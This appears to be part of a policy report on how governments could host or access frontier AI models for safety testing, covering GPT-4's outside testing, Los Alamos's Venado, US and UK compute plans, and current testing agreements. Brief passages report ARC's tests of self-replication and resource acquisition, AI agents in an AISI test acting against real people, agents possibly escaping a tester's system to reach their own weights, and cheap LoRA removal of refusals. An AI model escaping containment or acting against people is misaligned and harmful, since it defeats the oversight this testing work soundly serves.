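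Hurel and colleagues use three levels of access. Black-box access, the lowest, shows the tester only the model's answers. Grey-box access adds some internal information or the ability to fine-tune, and white-box access covers everything, including the weights. These levels don't depend entirely on where the model runs. A developer can give white-box access on its own machines, or hand over a copy under a contract that forbids fine-tuning. A government that wanted to study GPT-4's internals therefore didn't necessarily have to host it.

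| Choice | Who controls the weights | What it allowed | What it ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| API access | The developer | Prompting the newest version, almost at once | Classified questions and most study of the internals |
| Developer's machines | The developer | Fine-tuning and study of the internals, if the developer agreed | Classified questions and work out of the developer's sight |
| Rented enclave | The government, on a cloud company's hardware | Private questions, a fixed version, fine-tuning and study of the internals | Classified questions in an ordinary cloud, and independence from the cloud company |
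| Public machine | The government | The same as an enclave, plus classified questions on a classified machine | A quick start and easy updates |

In its November 2023 plan for the AI Safety Institute, the UK government said the institute might develop tools such as secure methods of fine-tuning models with sensitive data. Such a method would be useful under any of the last three choices, and under the second it would have to protect the data from the developer.

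### How outsiders tested GPT-4

OpenAI used outside testers before it released GPT-4, according to its *GPT-4 System Card*. It began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, the month GPT-4 finished training. More than 50 took part, with backgrounds that included cybersecurity, chemistry, nuclear risks, law and education. They tested early versions of the model and later ones with some of the safety measures in place.

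The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose testing team later became METR, assessed whether GPT-4 could acquire resources and copy itself without human help. ARC received several early versions but could not fine-tune them. It never had the final version, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving some problems. ARC concluded that the versions it tested were ineffective at these tasks.

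OpenAI does not say where the weights were during this work, but the details are consistent with ARC using the model remotely on OpenAI's machines. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware could fine-tune the model, which ARC could not do. OpenAI also describes ARC's test program as running on a cloud service with an account for a language-model API. An ordinary rented server is enough for that setup because the model runs elsewhere.

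ARC's access limited its test, and a bigger computer wouldn't have removed those limits. OpenAI wrote that ARC would have to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could judge the released model reliably. OpenAI could have allowed both without giving up the weights. In August 2023 it began letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5, an earlier model, through its API, while the weights stayed on its cloud.

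Some experts tested GPT-4's knowledge of nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons. They also put their questions to ordinary search engines, so the questions were presumably not classified. Government weapons specialists could not have put questions that drew on classified knowledge to GPT-4 or the search engines in this way.

A government host might also have had to replace its copy repeatedly, because OpenAI kept changing the model during the outside experts' tests. OpenAI carried out its own adversarial testing of the launch version on 10 March 2023, four days before the release. A tester with API access can move to a new version by changing a line in a program, while a host has to receive another 3.6 TB, install it and check that it works.

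### Secrecy, speed and staying current

Hosting a model is most useful when the questions are secret. A list of questions about a nerve agent can reveal what a government knows or fears, even if the model can't answer them. From March 2023, OpenAI promised not to train on API customers' data without their consent and normally to delete it after 30 days. That would satisfy many businesses, but classified material has to stay on approved systems, whatever the supplier promises. The AI Security Institute has since pointed out that state testers can bring national-security information to their tests. To put that information in a prompt, they need the model to run on a system approved for it.

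Keeping the developer from seeing the test also keeps the questions useful for testing later models. If the questions end up in the next model's training data, deliberately or by accident, that model may do well because it has memorised the answers. A tester could reduce this risk by writing new questions each time, but experts need a long time to write good questions about dangerous subjects.

API access gives results sooner. On the slowest schedule estimated for Frontier, Hogarth's team would have had its first result on 13 November 2023, a week after OpenAI announced a new version, GPT-4 Turbo. With API access, the team could have tested GPT-4 from a laptop in June and started on GPT-4 Turbo when OpenAI made it available.

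A hosted copy also leaves out part of what the public uses. OpenAI monitored GPT-4's users partly with separate classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories. These are outside the weights, so a test of the weights alone can't show whether OpenAI would catch someone misusing the model. But testing without monitoring is useful for learning what a thief could do with the model.

A host has a fixed version of the model that the developer can't change during a test. This was only a limited argument for hosting, because OpenAI also offered dated versions of GPT-4 through its API, including those of 14 March and 13 June. Testers had to trust OpenAI to leave these versions unchanged and could use them only until OpenAI withdrew them, but they were probably good enough for a test lasting a few days.

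API access was the better choice for most of what the British and American governments wanted to know in 2023. It didn't suit classified questions, and it gave testers little help in studying the model's internals, though OpenAI could have supported that study on its own machines. The governments strictly needed to host the model themselves only if they had to keep their questions secret from the developer, and a classified government machine would then have been a much better place for the weights than Frontier or Perlmutter.

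### OpenAI's models on Venado

OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, published on 30 January 2025, announced an agreement to install o1 or another o-series model on Venado, a government supercomputer at Los Alamos. The o-series models work through a problem at length before they answer. Microsoft would help install the model, and researchers at all three weapons laboratories would share it.

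Los Alamos National Laboratory put Venado into service in 2024 and used it in its first year for open research on subjects such as materials, disease and the power grid. When the agreement came out, the laboratory said it would move Venado to a classified network (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). It later explained that it had always planned to do this, so the move doesn't show that OpenAI demanded it.

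On 28 August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado had moved earlier in the year and was now running o3. NNSA (2025), the federal agency that oversees the weapons laboratories, mentioned only "o-series" models in its own announcement. Both announcements describe the model as running on Venado's own GPUs. A machine on a classified network can't send prompts to OpenAI's public API, so the weights must have been on government systems.

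Venado has 2,560 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips, which combine a CPU with a GPU of the H100's generation. If each has 96 GB of GPU memory, the standard amount for the first version, the total is about 246 TB, less than the 328 TB Perlmutter had in 2023. OpenAI has not published o3's size, but GPT-4 at its reported size would need about 46 of Venado's chips. The US government had owned machines with enough memory for years before OpenAI agreed to put a model on one.

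Venado shows that a frontier developer can run a model on a government's classified machine and that the two sides can agree on security terms. It is weaker evidence of how quickly they could have done so in 2023. The parties had already signed the agreement by the first announcement, and the second came exactly 30 weeks later. Part of that time was spent moving the whole machine to another network, and o3 may have been running before the laboratory announced it. Even so, the estimate of six to twelve weeks for Perlmutter, which includes no time for extra security work, looks optimistic for a test that needed a classified network.

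The model was also no longer OpenAI's newest. Los Alamos called o3 the "latest" reasoning model, but OpenAI had released GPT-5 three weeks earlier. This is a drawback for safety testers who need to know about the model the public is using, though it hardly matters to a physicist who wants help with a calculation.

Los Alamos said Venado would be used for research on national-security problems, including the ageing of plutonium and protection against biological threats. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* described the deal as part of OpenAI's effort to work with the Trump administration and support American leadership. OpenAI hoped the deal would lead to wider safety work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI and the laboratory had already assessed together whether OpenAI's models could help someone make a biological weapon. But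 neither presented Venado as a place to test o3 before release, and o3 had been on public sale since April.

OpenAI also kept some influence over how the laboratories used the model. It promised "careful and selective review of use cases" in nuclear security, with advice from OpenAI researchers who had security clearances. A government that wanted to test a model without the developer's involvement would have had to negotiate different terms.

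### How government testers reach models now

The US centre that tests frontier models began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. The federal government has since replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Terrill, 2026, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*), and the centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is still part of NIST, though in October Reuters relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of its senior officials (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026).

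The centre gets access to American companies' models through voluntary agreements. It signed the first ones with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and later renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often provided versions with reduced or no safeguards, which ordinary API customers can't get.

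NIST does not specify whether the centre received these models' weights or only a private connection to them, and "providing" a model could mean either. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, where a connection to a developer's ordinary cloud wouldn't be possible. For those tests, the weights could be on a government machine like Venado or in a classified commercial cloud. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre leads the unclassified evaluations and works with the Departments of Defense and Energy and the intelligence agencies on others. Another agency may therefore run the classified machine.

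A presidential order has added another voluntary route by asking companies to share previews of powerful models with the government before release, according to CBS News' August 2026 article *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The administration had still not published the framework by 10 September, CBS News reported, so outsiders couldn't check what kind of access it asks for.

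The centre does host models whose developers publish the weights. In 2025 it tested three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek by running the weights itself instead of using an API, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. This kept the government's questions off DeepSeek's servers. For DeepSeek V4 in 2026, NIST reports that the centre used H200 and B200 GPUs, newer Nvidia chips than the H100, in a commercial cloud. Its staff reproduced one of DeepSeek's published benchmark results to check that they had set the model up correctly. The US government's testers therefore rented machines for this work instead of using a national supercomputer, even though the weights were freely available.

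Britain's AI Security Institute also relies on developers' goodwill because it has no legal power to make a company share a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. They think this way of working is under threat. It has been productive so far, and Hurel and colleagues report that the institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025.

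The AI Security Institute has often had access to models before release. With its American counterpart, it tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. In 2025 it examined an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 and described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "voluntary collaborations". It signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind that December and announced a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026. There is no public evidence that the institute hosts these models. Its public list of work from February 2024 to October 2026 has no entry about holding a closed model's weights, though a developer might want such an arrangement kept secret.

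The institute has also tested models with published weights, including DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Some of its research uses a model's internals to monitor its behaviour. Researchers can develop such methods using published weights, but they can't learn from those weights whether the methods work on a closed model.

Recent tests provide another reason for isolation. In August 2026 the institute reported that AI agents with internet access had taken sustained action against real people during a cybersecurity test. It paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes it made before resuming most of its work, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre. The changes include tighter limits on internet access and monitoring of tests as they run. If the tester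 uses the model through an API, an agent that breaks out of the tester's system still has to get into the developer's system to reach its own weights. If the tester hosts the model, the agent and its weights may be on the same network, so the tester has to protect the weights from the model as well as from people.

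## What the two national plans proposed and what was built

The NAIRR Task Force and Ghahramani's panel both published plans for more public AI computing in early 2023, shortly before GPT-4's release. The machines they proposed were far larger than the 56 A100s needed for a hosted test of GPT-4, so a tester would have cared more about who could use the machines, on what terms and how soon than about their size.

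### The American plan

The NAIRR Task Force asked for $2.6 billion over six years. It wanted about $2.25 billion for computers, data and related services, $370 million for an organisation to run the system, and $30 million for outside evaluation. Federal agencies would put $750 million into new resources every two years, and each purchase would stay in use for six years.

The Task Force wanted to spread the money across several machines, with at least six awards in each round. Each award would be capped at $200 million, of which $90 million would pay for hardware and $110 million for running it. Researchers would reach all the machines through one website.

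The Task Force based its budget on how much computing ordinary researchers used, and gave little weight to the cost of training a frontier model. It took one agency's spending on advanced computing between 2016 and 2021, allowed for unmet demand, and arrived at about $53 million per 1,000 users. It then assumed that an AI researcher would need about as much computing as a typical supercomputer user.

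The first capacity goal was 48 to 60 million hours on nodes with four GPUs. The Task Force's examples treat this as a yearly amount, so it converts easily to a number of GPUs running all year:

number of GPUs = node-hours × 4 ÷ 8,760 hours in a year

The result is about 22,000 to 27,000 GPUs, a range that includes the 25,000 on which OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4. These GPUs would supply 192 to 240 million GPU-hours a year. GPT-4's training reportedly took 56 million, about a quarter of that. The goal for the end of the second year was three times as high, equivalent to 64,000 to 82,000 GPUs.

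The Task Force did not name a chip, and the comparison with GPT-4 assumes A100s. At one-third utilisation, the same training would take about 143 million GPU-hours on V100s, or 60% to 75% of the first goal, and about 18 million on H100s, or less than a tenth of that goal.

In one example, the Task Force calculated that the first goal could give 25,000 researchers 1,000 hours each and still let 40 teams a year work on problems at GPT-3's scale. If the total is 50 million node-hours, each team would get 2.5 million GPU-hours. Training GPT-3 takes about 2.1 million GPU-hours on V100s but only about 840,000 on A100s, which suggests that the Task Force had older chips in mind or allowed for failed attempts.

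The Task Force also wanted at least one machine that could train a model with a trillion parameters. This specification is loose because training time also depends on the amount of text. At Nvidia's 2020 price of $199,000 for a server with eight A100s, the largest hardware award would buy about 3,600 A100s if none of it went to the network or storage. Those A100s could train a dense trillion-parameter model in about 55 days on 300 billion tokens, the amount used for GPT-3, but would take ten years on the 20 trillion tokens that Oak Ridge's researchers assumed for such a model. GPT-4's reported training would take 21 months on the same hardware.

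The budget also looks tight for 22,000 GPUs. The Task Force expected about 45% of a typical award to go on hardware. At that share, a $750 million round would provide $338 million for hardware, enough for at most 13,600 A100s at the 2020 price. The agencies would have needed large discounts, cheaper GPUs or a substantial contribution from existing machines to reach 22,000. The Task Force did plan to include existing machines, and it made no allowance for falling GPU prices.

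### Whether a tester could have used NAIRR

The smallest NAIRR awards would have provided about $1,000 of computing, and applicants would have had a decision in less than two weeks. At $1 to $2 per GPU-hour, that would buy 500 to 1,000 GPU-hours, about what a question-and-answer test of GPT-4 needs. However, the Task Force had classes of students in mind for these awards, and a tester would have needed 56 GPUs at once.

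Panels would have reviewed larger requests four times a year. Federal agencies could also have handed out their own share of computing time, which might have been quicker for a government team. But machines the government already owned would have kept their own approval procedures, so a NAIRR user who wanted to use Frontier would still have needed the Energy Department's approval.

The plan divided the system into an open zone and a secure one, NAIRR-Secure. The secure zone would have had separate enclaves, security monitoring and checks on everything users took out. The Task Force meant it for medical records and sensitive government data, but a developer would have wanted much the same protection for a model's weights. The secure zone would probably have opened later because the legal questions were harder.

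Some other rules suited academic research better than safety testing. The Task Force wanted a public register of projects listing each team's research questions, methods and data, and it expected users to publish their results and code as far as possible.

The plan named AI testing and safety as research areas and proposed connecting researchers to testbeds, which are shared environments for trying out AI systems. Some testbeds would compare methods, while others, called validation testbeds, would help developers decide whether a system was ready for the next stage of development. The Task Force wrote that these were for early-stage research "rather than for the purpose of validating commercial products". An official test of whether GPT-4 was safe to release would have been very close to validating a commercial product. A university could still have proposed studying GPT-4 as ordinary research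 if OpenAI had supplied the model.

Even with immediate funding, NAIRR could not have helped anyone in 2023. The Task Force allowed up to 21 months between the programme's launch and its first operations, so NAIRR might not have opened until October 2024. The Task Force suggested a pilot on existing machines as a faster option.

### The British plan

The UK government's panel recommended an AI Research Resource (AIRR) with at least 3,000 "top-spec" accelerators by summer 2023, and an exascale supercomputer by 2026.

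The panel published no formula for the 3,000 figure. It said it had considered the supply available to British academics, investment by other countries, and the needs of a growing research community that also wanted to train large models. For comparison, it cited the training of BLOOM, which used 384 A100s, and of GLM-130B, a Chinese model that used 768 for more than two months. A machine with 3,000 A100s could run both projects at once with 1,848 chips left for other users, and would have about three times as many A100s as British researchers already shared.

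A cluster of 3,000 GPUs was reasonable for academic work, including models about the size of GPT-3, but small for training a frontier model. GPT-4's reported training run would take just over two years on 3,000 A100s, or about eight months on 3,000 H100s. Hosting GPT-4 would take less than 2% of either cluster.

The exascale project could have added more AI capacity than the AIRR. The panel wanted a first phase of at least 250 petaflops at 64-bit precision, about twelve times ARCHER2's speed. Reaching that speed with Frontier's chips would take about 7,900 MI250Xs, which together have more than three times the 16-bit speed of 3,000 A100s. The panel wanted this hardware "immediately", but suppliers had told it that an exascale machine would take about 18 months to deliver after the contract.

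The panel came closest to proposing a hosted test when it wrote that public systems should let companies' models "be securely shared through structured access to select users". Structured access lets people use a model under controls without receiving their own copy, and a government tester could have been one of the selected users. The panel didn't explain why a company would agree to this. Its formal recommendation for the AIRR covered accelerators, datasets and staff but not model sharing, so ministers could have carried it out in full without hosting any commercial models.

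### Anthropic's 100,000 GPUs

Anthropic had recommended a much larger cluster in its June 2022 response to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Request for Information (RFI) on Implementing the Initial Findings and Recommendations* (2022). It would have had about 100,000 GPUs and cost roughly $4 billion for three years. The British panel quoted the 100,000 figure and recommended 3% of it, or about 3,000 GPUs. Britain has about a fifth of America's population, so a proportionate cluster would have had around 20,000.

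Anthropic wanted about 30% of the cluster it proposed, or 30,000 GPUs, to go to researchers building models on an industrial scale. That is slightly more GPUs than OpenAI reportedly used for GPT-4. The rest of the cluster would have served a wide range of smaller projects.

Anthropic's estimate works out to about $13,000 per GPU per year, while NAIRR's first round allowed $4,600 to $5,700. NAIRR's figure is lower partly because it spreads the cost of the hardware over six years instead of three. The Task Force may also have underestimated the price of a cluster suitable for training large models.

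Anthropic suggested a far more modest goal for an early version of NAIRR, which was to be able to run one experiment on more than 100 accelerators. That many accelerators would have been enough to host GPT-4. Anthropic also wanted NAIRR to host testing environments, and pointed out that studying an existing model costs much less than developing one.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a similar case to a Senate committee in *Securing U.S. Leadership in Emerging Compute Technologies* (2022). He expected companies to keep defining the frontier, but argued that academics needed enough computing to work close to it so that they could help with "safety validation and analysis of cutting-edge systems". In testimony to the House of Representatives, he put the cost of training a frontier model at $50 million to $100 million in 2022 and 2023, compared with $10,000 to $100,000 before 2020.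 Universities couldn't build their own GPT-4 at these costs, though they may still have had the hardware to test such a model.

### Whether researchers were short of compute

Evidence of a shortage was mixed. Anthropic cited Canada's national computing service, which in 2022 awarded researchers 24% of the GPUs they requested. The British facilities were also close to full.

In April 2023, however, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published a survey of more than 400 AI researchers. Respondents were more likely to name a lack of talented people than a lack of computing as the main limit on their work. Those who already used the most computing were the most worried about not having enough.

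The Canadian figure probably overstates the shortage, because people ask for more computing when it is free. A survey can understate it, because a researcher who never considered training a large model won't report lacking the GPUs for it. CSET's result is still a good reason to doubt that hardware alone would have helped most researchers.

### Governing large grants of compute

Five AI policy researchers thought the British panel had missed an opportunity. Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues, in *Response to the UK’s Future of Compute Review*, complained that it had given the risks of AI one short paragraph and no practical recommendations. Their co-signatories were Lennart Heim and Markus Anderljung, both of GovAI, and Girish Sastry of OpenAI. They welcomed the AIRR itself and made four proposals:

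- Researchers who receive more computing should have to meet stricter safety requirements.
- Companies should report very large training runs to the government, and might later need a licence for them.
- Companies that sell computing should check who their largest AI customers are.
- The AIRR should give academics API access to frontier models as well as computing.

Their criticism is mostly fair. The panel did suggest funding research into ways of monitoring how people use large amounts of computing, but only as something the government "could" do.

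The fourth proposal is the most relevant to testing. Whittlestone and colleagues argued that if academics wanted computing to examine frontier models, access to the companies' own models would achieve this more directly. It would also have been much quicker than buying 3,000 accelerators.

Heim and Anderljung (2022) had already worked out a version of this idea for the United States in *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. They estimated that researchers in an earlier study of anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3 would have paid OpenAI around $24 for 10,000 prompts and 10,000 answers of about 20 tokens each. Training PaLM cost an estimated $9 million to $23 million.

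Heim and Anderljung proposed a common platform that would give researchers access to many models. NAIRR would host some of them, while companies that wanted more control could keep theirs on their own machines. Researchers could spend their NAIRR budgets on models hosted either way, and the platform would support fine-tuning and interpretability research. Heim and Anderljung thought the hardest part would be persuading companies to take part, and suggested paying them and promising strong cybersecurity. The final American plan did not centre on such a platform, but it let companies contribute models in exchange for access to NAIRR.

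Heim and Anderljung also wanted reviewers to look harder at projects that used more computing. They argued that a model's abilities tend to grow with the computing used to train it, and that computing is easier to measure than data quality. This approach makes sense for new models but works badly for tests of finished ones. Removing GPT-4's refusals with LoRA would take only 70 to 400 GPU-hours, so a reviewer who looked only at the size of the request would approve it. Their proposal partly covers this case by requiring separate permission to use models with a high potential for misuse.

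### Public money and cloud companies

Another objection was that a public resource could become a subsidy for the largest technology companies. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *NAIRR RFI 2021 Responses* (2021) contains 84 submissions answering the US government's 2021 request for comments on NAIRR. In October 2021, two American research organisations, the AI Now Institute and Data & Society, argued that running NAIRR on commercial clouds would make researchers more dependent on the companies whose dominance it was supposed to reduce.

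The Task Force wanted a mixture of public machines and commercial cloud, with the balance depending on the results of each funding round. It planned to negotiate discounts and to have at least 18 providers, which would make it harder for one company to take most of the money. Publicly owned machines wouldn't have fully prevented this concentration, because most of the money for hardware would still have gone to a few chip makers.

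The cloud's main advantage was speed. Anthropic wanted cloud access in the first version of NAIRR because it was readily available, and the British panel suggested renting cloud computing while the government bought its own machines. Renting for a few days to run a test in 2023 would have cost very little. The objection to renting is stronger for a permanent national service, because researchers could be left with no alternative if prices rose.

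### Dawn and Isambard-AI

Within ten days of the panel's report, the British government promised around £900 million for the exascale machine and the AIRR in its Budget of 15 March 2023, according to the UK government's *Government commits up to £3.5 billion to future of tech and science* (2023). A week later the science minister, George Freeman (2023), said in *ICT*, a written answer to Parliament, that the spending still needed business-case approval.

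Peter Coveney and a co-author wrote in *The UK’s lack of long-term vision on supercomputing does not compute* that the announcement left it unclear whether ministers wanted a separate AI machine or meant only that an exascale machine with GPUs would suit AI better than Britain's existing computers. Coveney had reason to be wary of official promises. In 2010 the responsible research council announced that Britain would have no national supercomputer after 2012, and he led the campaign against that decision.

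UK ministers wanted separate machines for AI. At the time of the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the government raised the budget of the AI Research Resource (AIRR) from £100 million to £300 million and confirmed that Cambridge would host Dawn and the University of Bristol would host the much larger Isambard-AI.

Dawn was running by the time of the summit. It has 1,024 Intel GPUs, the same type as Aurora's, across 256 nodes, and each GPU has 128 GB of memory. Eight nodes could hold GPT-4's reported weights. But a tester would have had to adapt the model's code to Intel's software, and few people had experience running very large language models on these chips. Dawn also supplied only about a third of the 3,000 accelerators the panel had wanted by that summer.

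Isambard-AI suited a hosted test far better. It uses Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips, so code written for A100s should need fewer changes. The first phase, with 168 chips, was working by spring 2024. If each chip has 96 GB of GPU memory, about 48 could run GPT-4 with room for prompts. Britain therefore had a suitable machine about a year after GPT-4's release, although the test would have used more than a quarter of its chips.

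The full machine opened in July 2025, two years late, with 5,448 accelerators. It alone has 80% more than the panel had asked for. At one-third utilisation, it could do the arithmetic for GPT-4's reported training in about four and a half months, compared with more than six and a half years for all of Britain's A100s in March 2023. Hosting a copy of GPT-4 would take less than 1% of the machine.

The government promised the Frontier AI Taskforce priority access to these machines, and the AI Safety Institute inherited the arrangement. Priority could have spared testers the long wait they would have faced on Britain's older machines. The government's later plan for allocating AIRR time also included a share for the institute, now the AI Security Institute, but neither commitment gave testers a right to a company's model weights.

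### The British exascale project

In October 2023, UKRI's *Preferred location for new supercomputer announced* named the University of Edinburgh as the likely site of the exascale project's first phase. The Labour government that took office in July 2024 cancelled the project a month later. It said its predecessor had promised £800 million for the exascale machine and another £500 million for the AIRR without setting the money aside. Isambard-AI went ahead because it already had funding.

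Policy changed again in January 2025, when Matt Clifford, a technology investor who advised the UK government, proposed raising publicly owned capacity to the equivalent of 100,000 GPUs by 2030, as Today in the Markets reported. Anthropic had proposed the same number for the United States in 2022. But companies may well have far larger machines by 2030, so 100,000 GPUs would be a much smaller share of the world's AI computing than in 2022.

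In June 2025 the UK government promised up to £750 million for a national supercomputer in Edinburgh. The trade association techUK welcomed the decision in its *Spending Review 2025* (2025) and noted that the machine would join those in Bristol and Cambridge. The government's *UK Compute Roadmap* followed in July and included the AI Security Institute's share of AIRR time. According to techUK, the government still needed to give more detail about how it would divide the time.

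In the meantime, researchers relied on older hardware. Facility directors had told Ghahramani's panel that ARCHER2 would close in 2025, but it was still running in early 2026.

### The NAIRR pilot

The United States did not provide the $2.6 billion on the Task Force's schedule. In July 2023, members of Congress introduced the CREATE AI Act to establish NAIRR, but that Congress ended in January 2025 without passing it. In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order directing the National Science Foundation (NSF) to start a pilot within 90 days. The pilot opened on 24 January 2024, exactly a year after the White House announced the full plan.

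NSF (2025) describes the pilot as a collaboration between universities, companies, non-profit organisations and government. The pilot drew mostly on existing machines, including Summit and Delta, and on donations. Nvidia promised $30 million in computing and software, and Microsoft promised $20 million in cloud credits. Together, these pledges equalled about 7% of what the Task Force had wanted to spend in the first two-year round. The pilot therefore made existing computers easier to access but added little new capacity.

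The donations also reversed the argument about cloud companies. Taxpayers weren't paying Microsoft and Nvidia for these contributions, but researchers now depended on the companies, which could decide what to offer and when to stop.

OpenAI's contribution was the most useful for safety testing. The company offered up to $1 million in credits for research on AI safety, evaluations and the effects of AI on society. At $0.06 per thousand tokens, that would pay for about 17 billion tokens, or more than 800 tests of 20 million tokens each. Researchers got API access to a frontier model through a public programme while OpenAI kept the weights, which was close to what Heim and Anderljung had recommended in 2022.

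The pilot also had its own version of NAIRR-Secure, which the National Institutes of Health and the Energy Department led.

NAIRR got an operations centre in September 2026, more than three and a half years after the Task Force's report. It is the counterpart of the organisation the Task Force wanted to run the system. The NSF's 2025 competition for the centre offered up to $35 million over five years, whereas the Task Force had budgeted about $60 million a year. An operations centre can make it easier for researchers to apply for time and find a suitable machine, but it doesn't supply the GPUs.

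### The Genesis Mission and the Energy Department's new machines

The largest new American machines came from the Energy Department instead. In October 2025 the department announced two AI systems for Argonne, in partnership with Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle. Equinox would have 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, and Solstice would have 100,000. The department also announced two systems with AMD chips for Oak Ridge. Lux was due in early 2026, and Discovery, Frontier's successor, was due in 2028.

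Solstice would give one laboratory as many GPUs as Anthropic had proposed for the whole NAIRR, and each would be several times as fast as an A100. A Blackwell GPU is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 at 16-bit precision, so Solstice would have about 30% of the estimated computing power of Meta's Prometheus data centre.

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 with an executive order directing the Energy Department to connect its laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI models in one platform. The platform is meant to speed up research in fields such as energy, materials and biology. The order gave the department a stronger reason to put companies' models on its machines. That could help a future safety team, because staff who have installed a model for physicists already know how to run and protect it. But the mission's purpose is still scientific discovery,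 and the safety team would have to negotiate its own access to the model.

The department was also moving away from buying a supercomputer and running it for scientists. Under the agreements with Nvidia, Oracle and AMD, the companies would contribute money or equipment and share the computing power. In 2026 Argonne was still asking for ideas on how to organise this. The Coalition for Academic Scientific Computation, which represents American university computing centres, replied that September. Its *Request for Information (RFI) on Opportunities and Business Models* (2026) urged Argonne to treat how researchers get access to its AI machines as part of the infrastructure.

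| Proposal | Target date | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| US pilot on existing machines | 2023 | Opened on 24 January 2024 |
| US first capacity goal, 22,000–27,000 GPUs | October 2024, if funded at once | No dedicated funding from Congress by that date |
| UK AIRR, at least 3,000 accelerators | Summer 2023 | 1,024 in Dawn by November 2023, and 5,448 in Isambard-AI by July 2025 |
| UK exascale machine | 2026 | Cancelled in August 2024, with new money for a national supercomputer in June 2025 |
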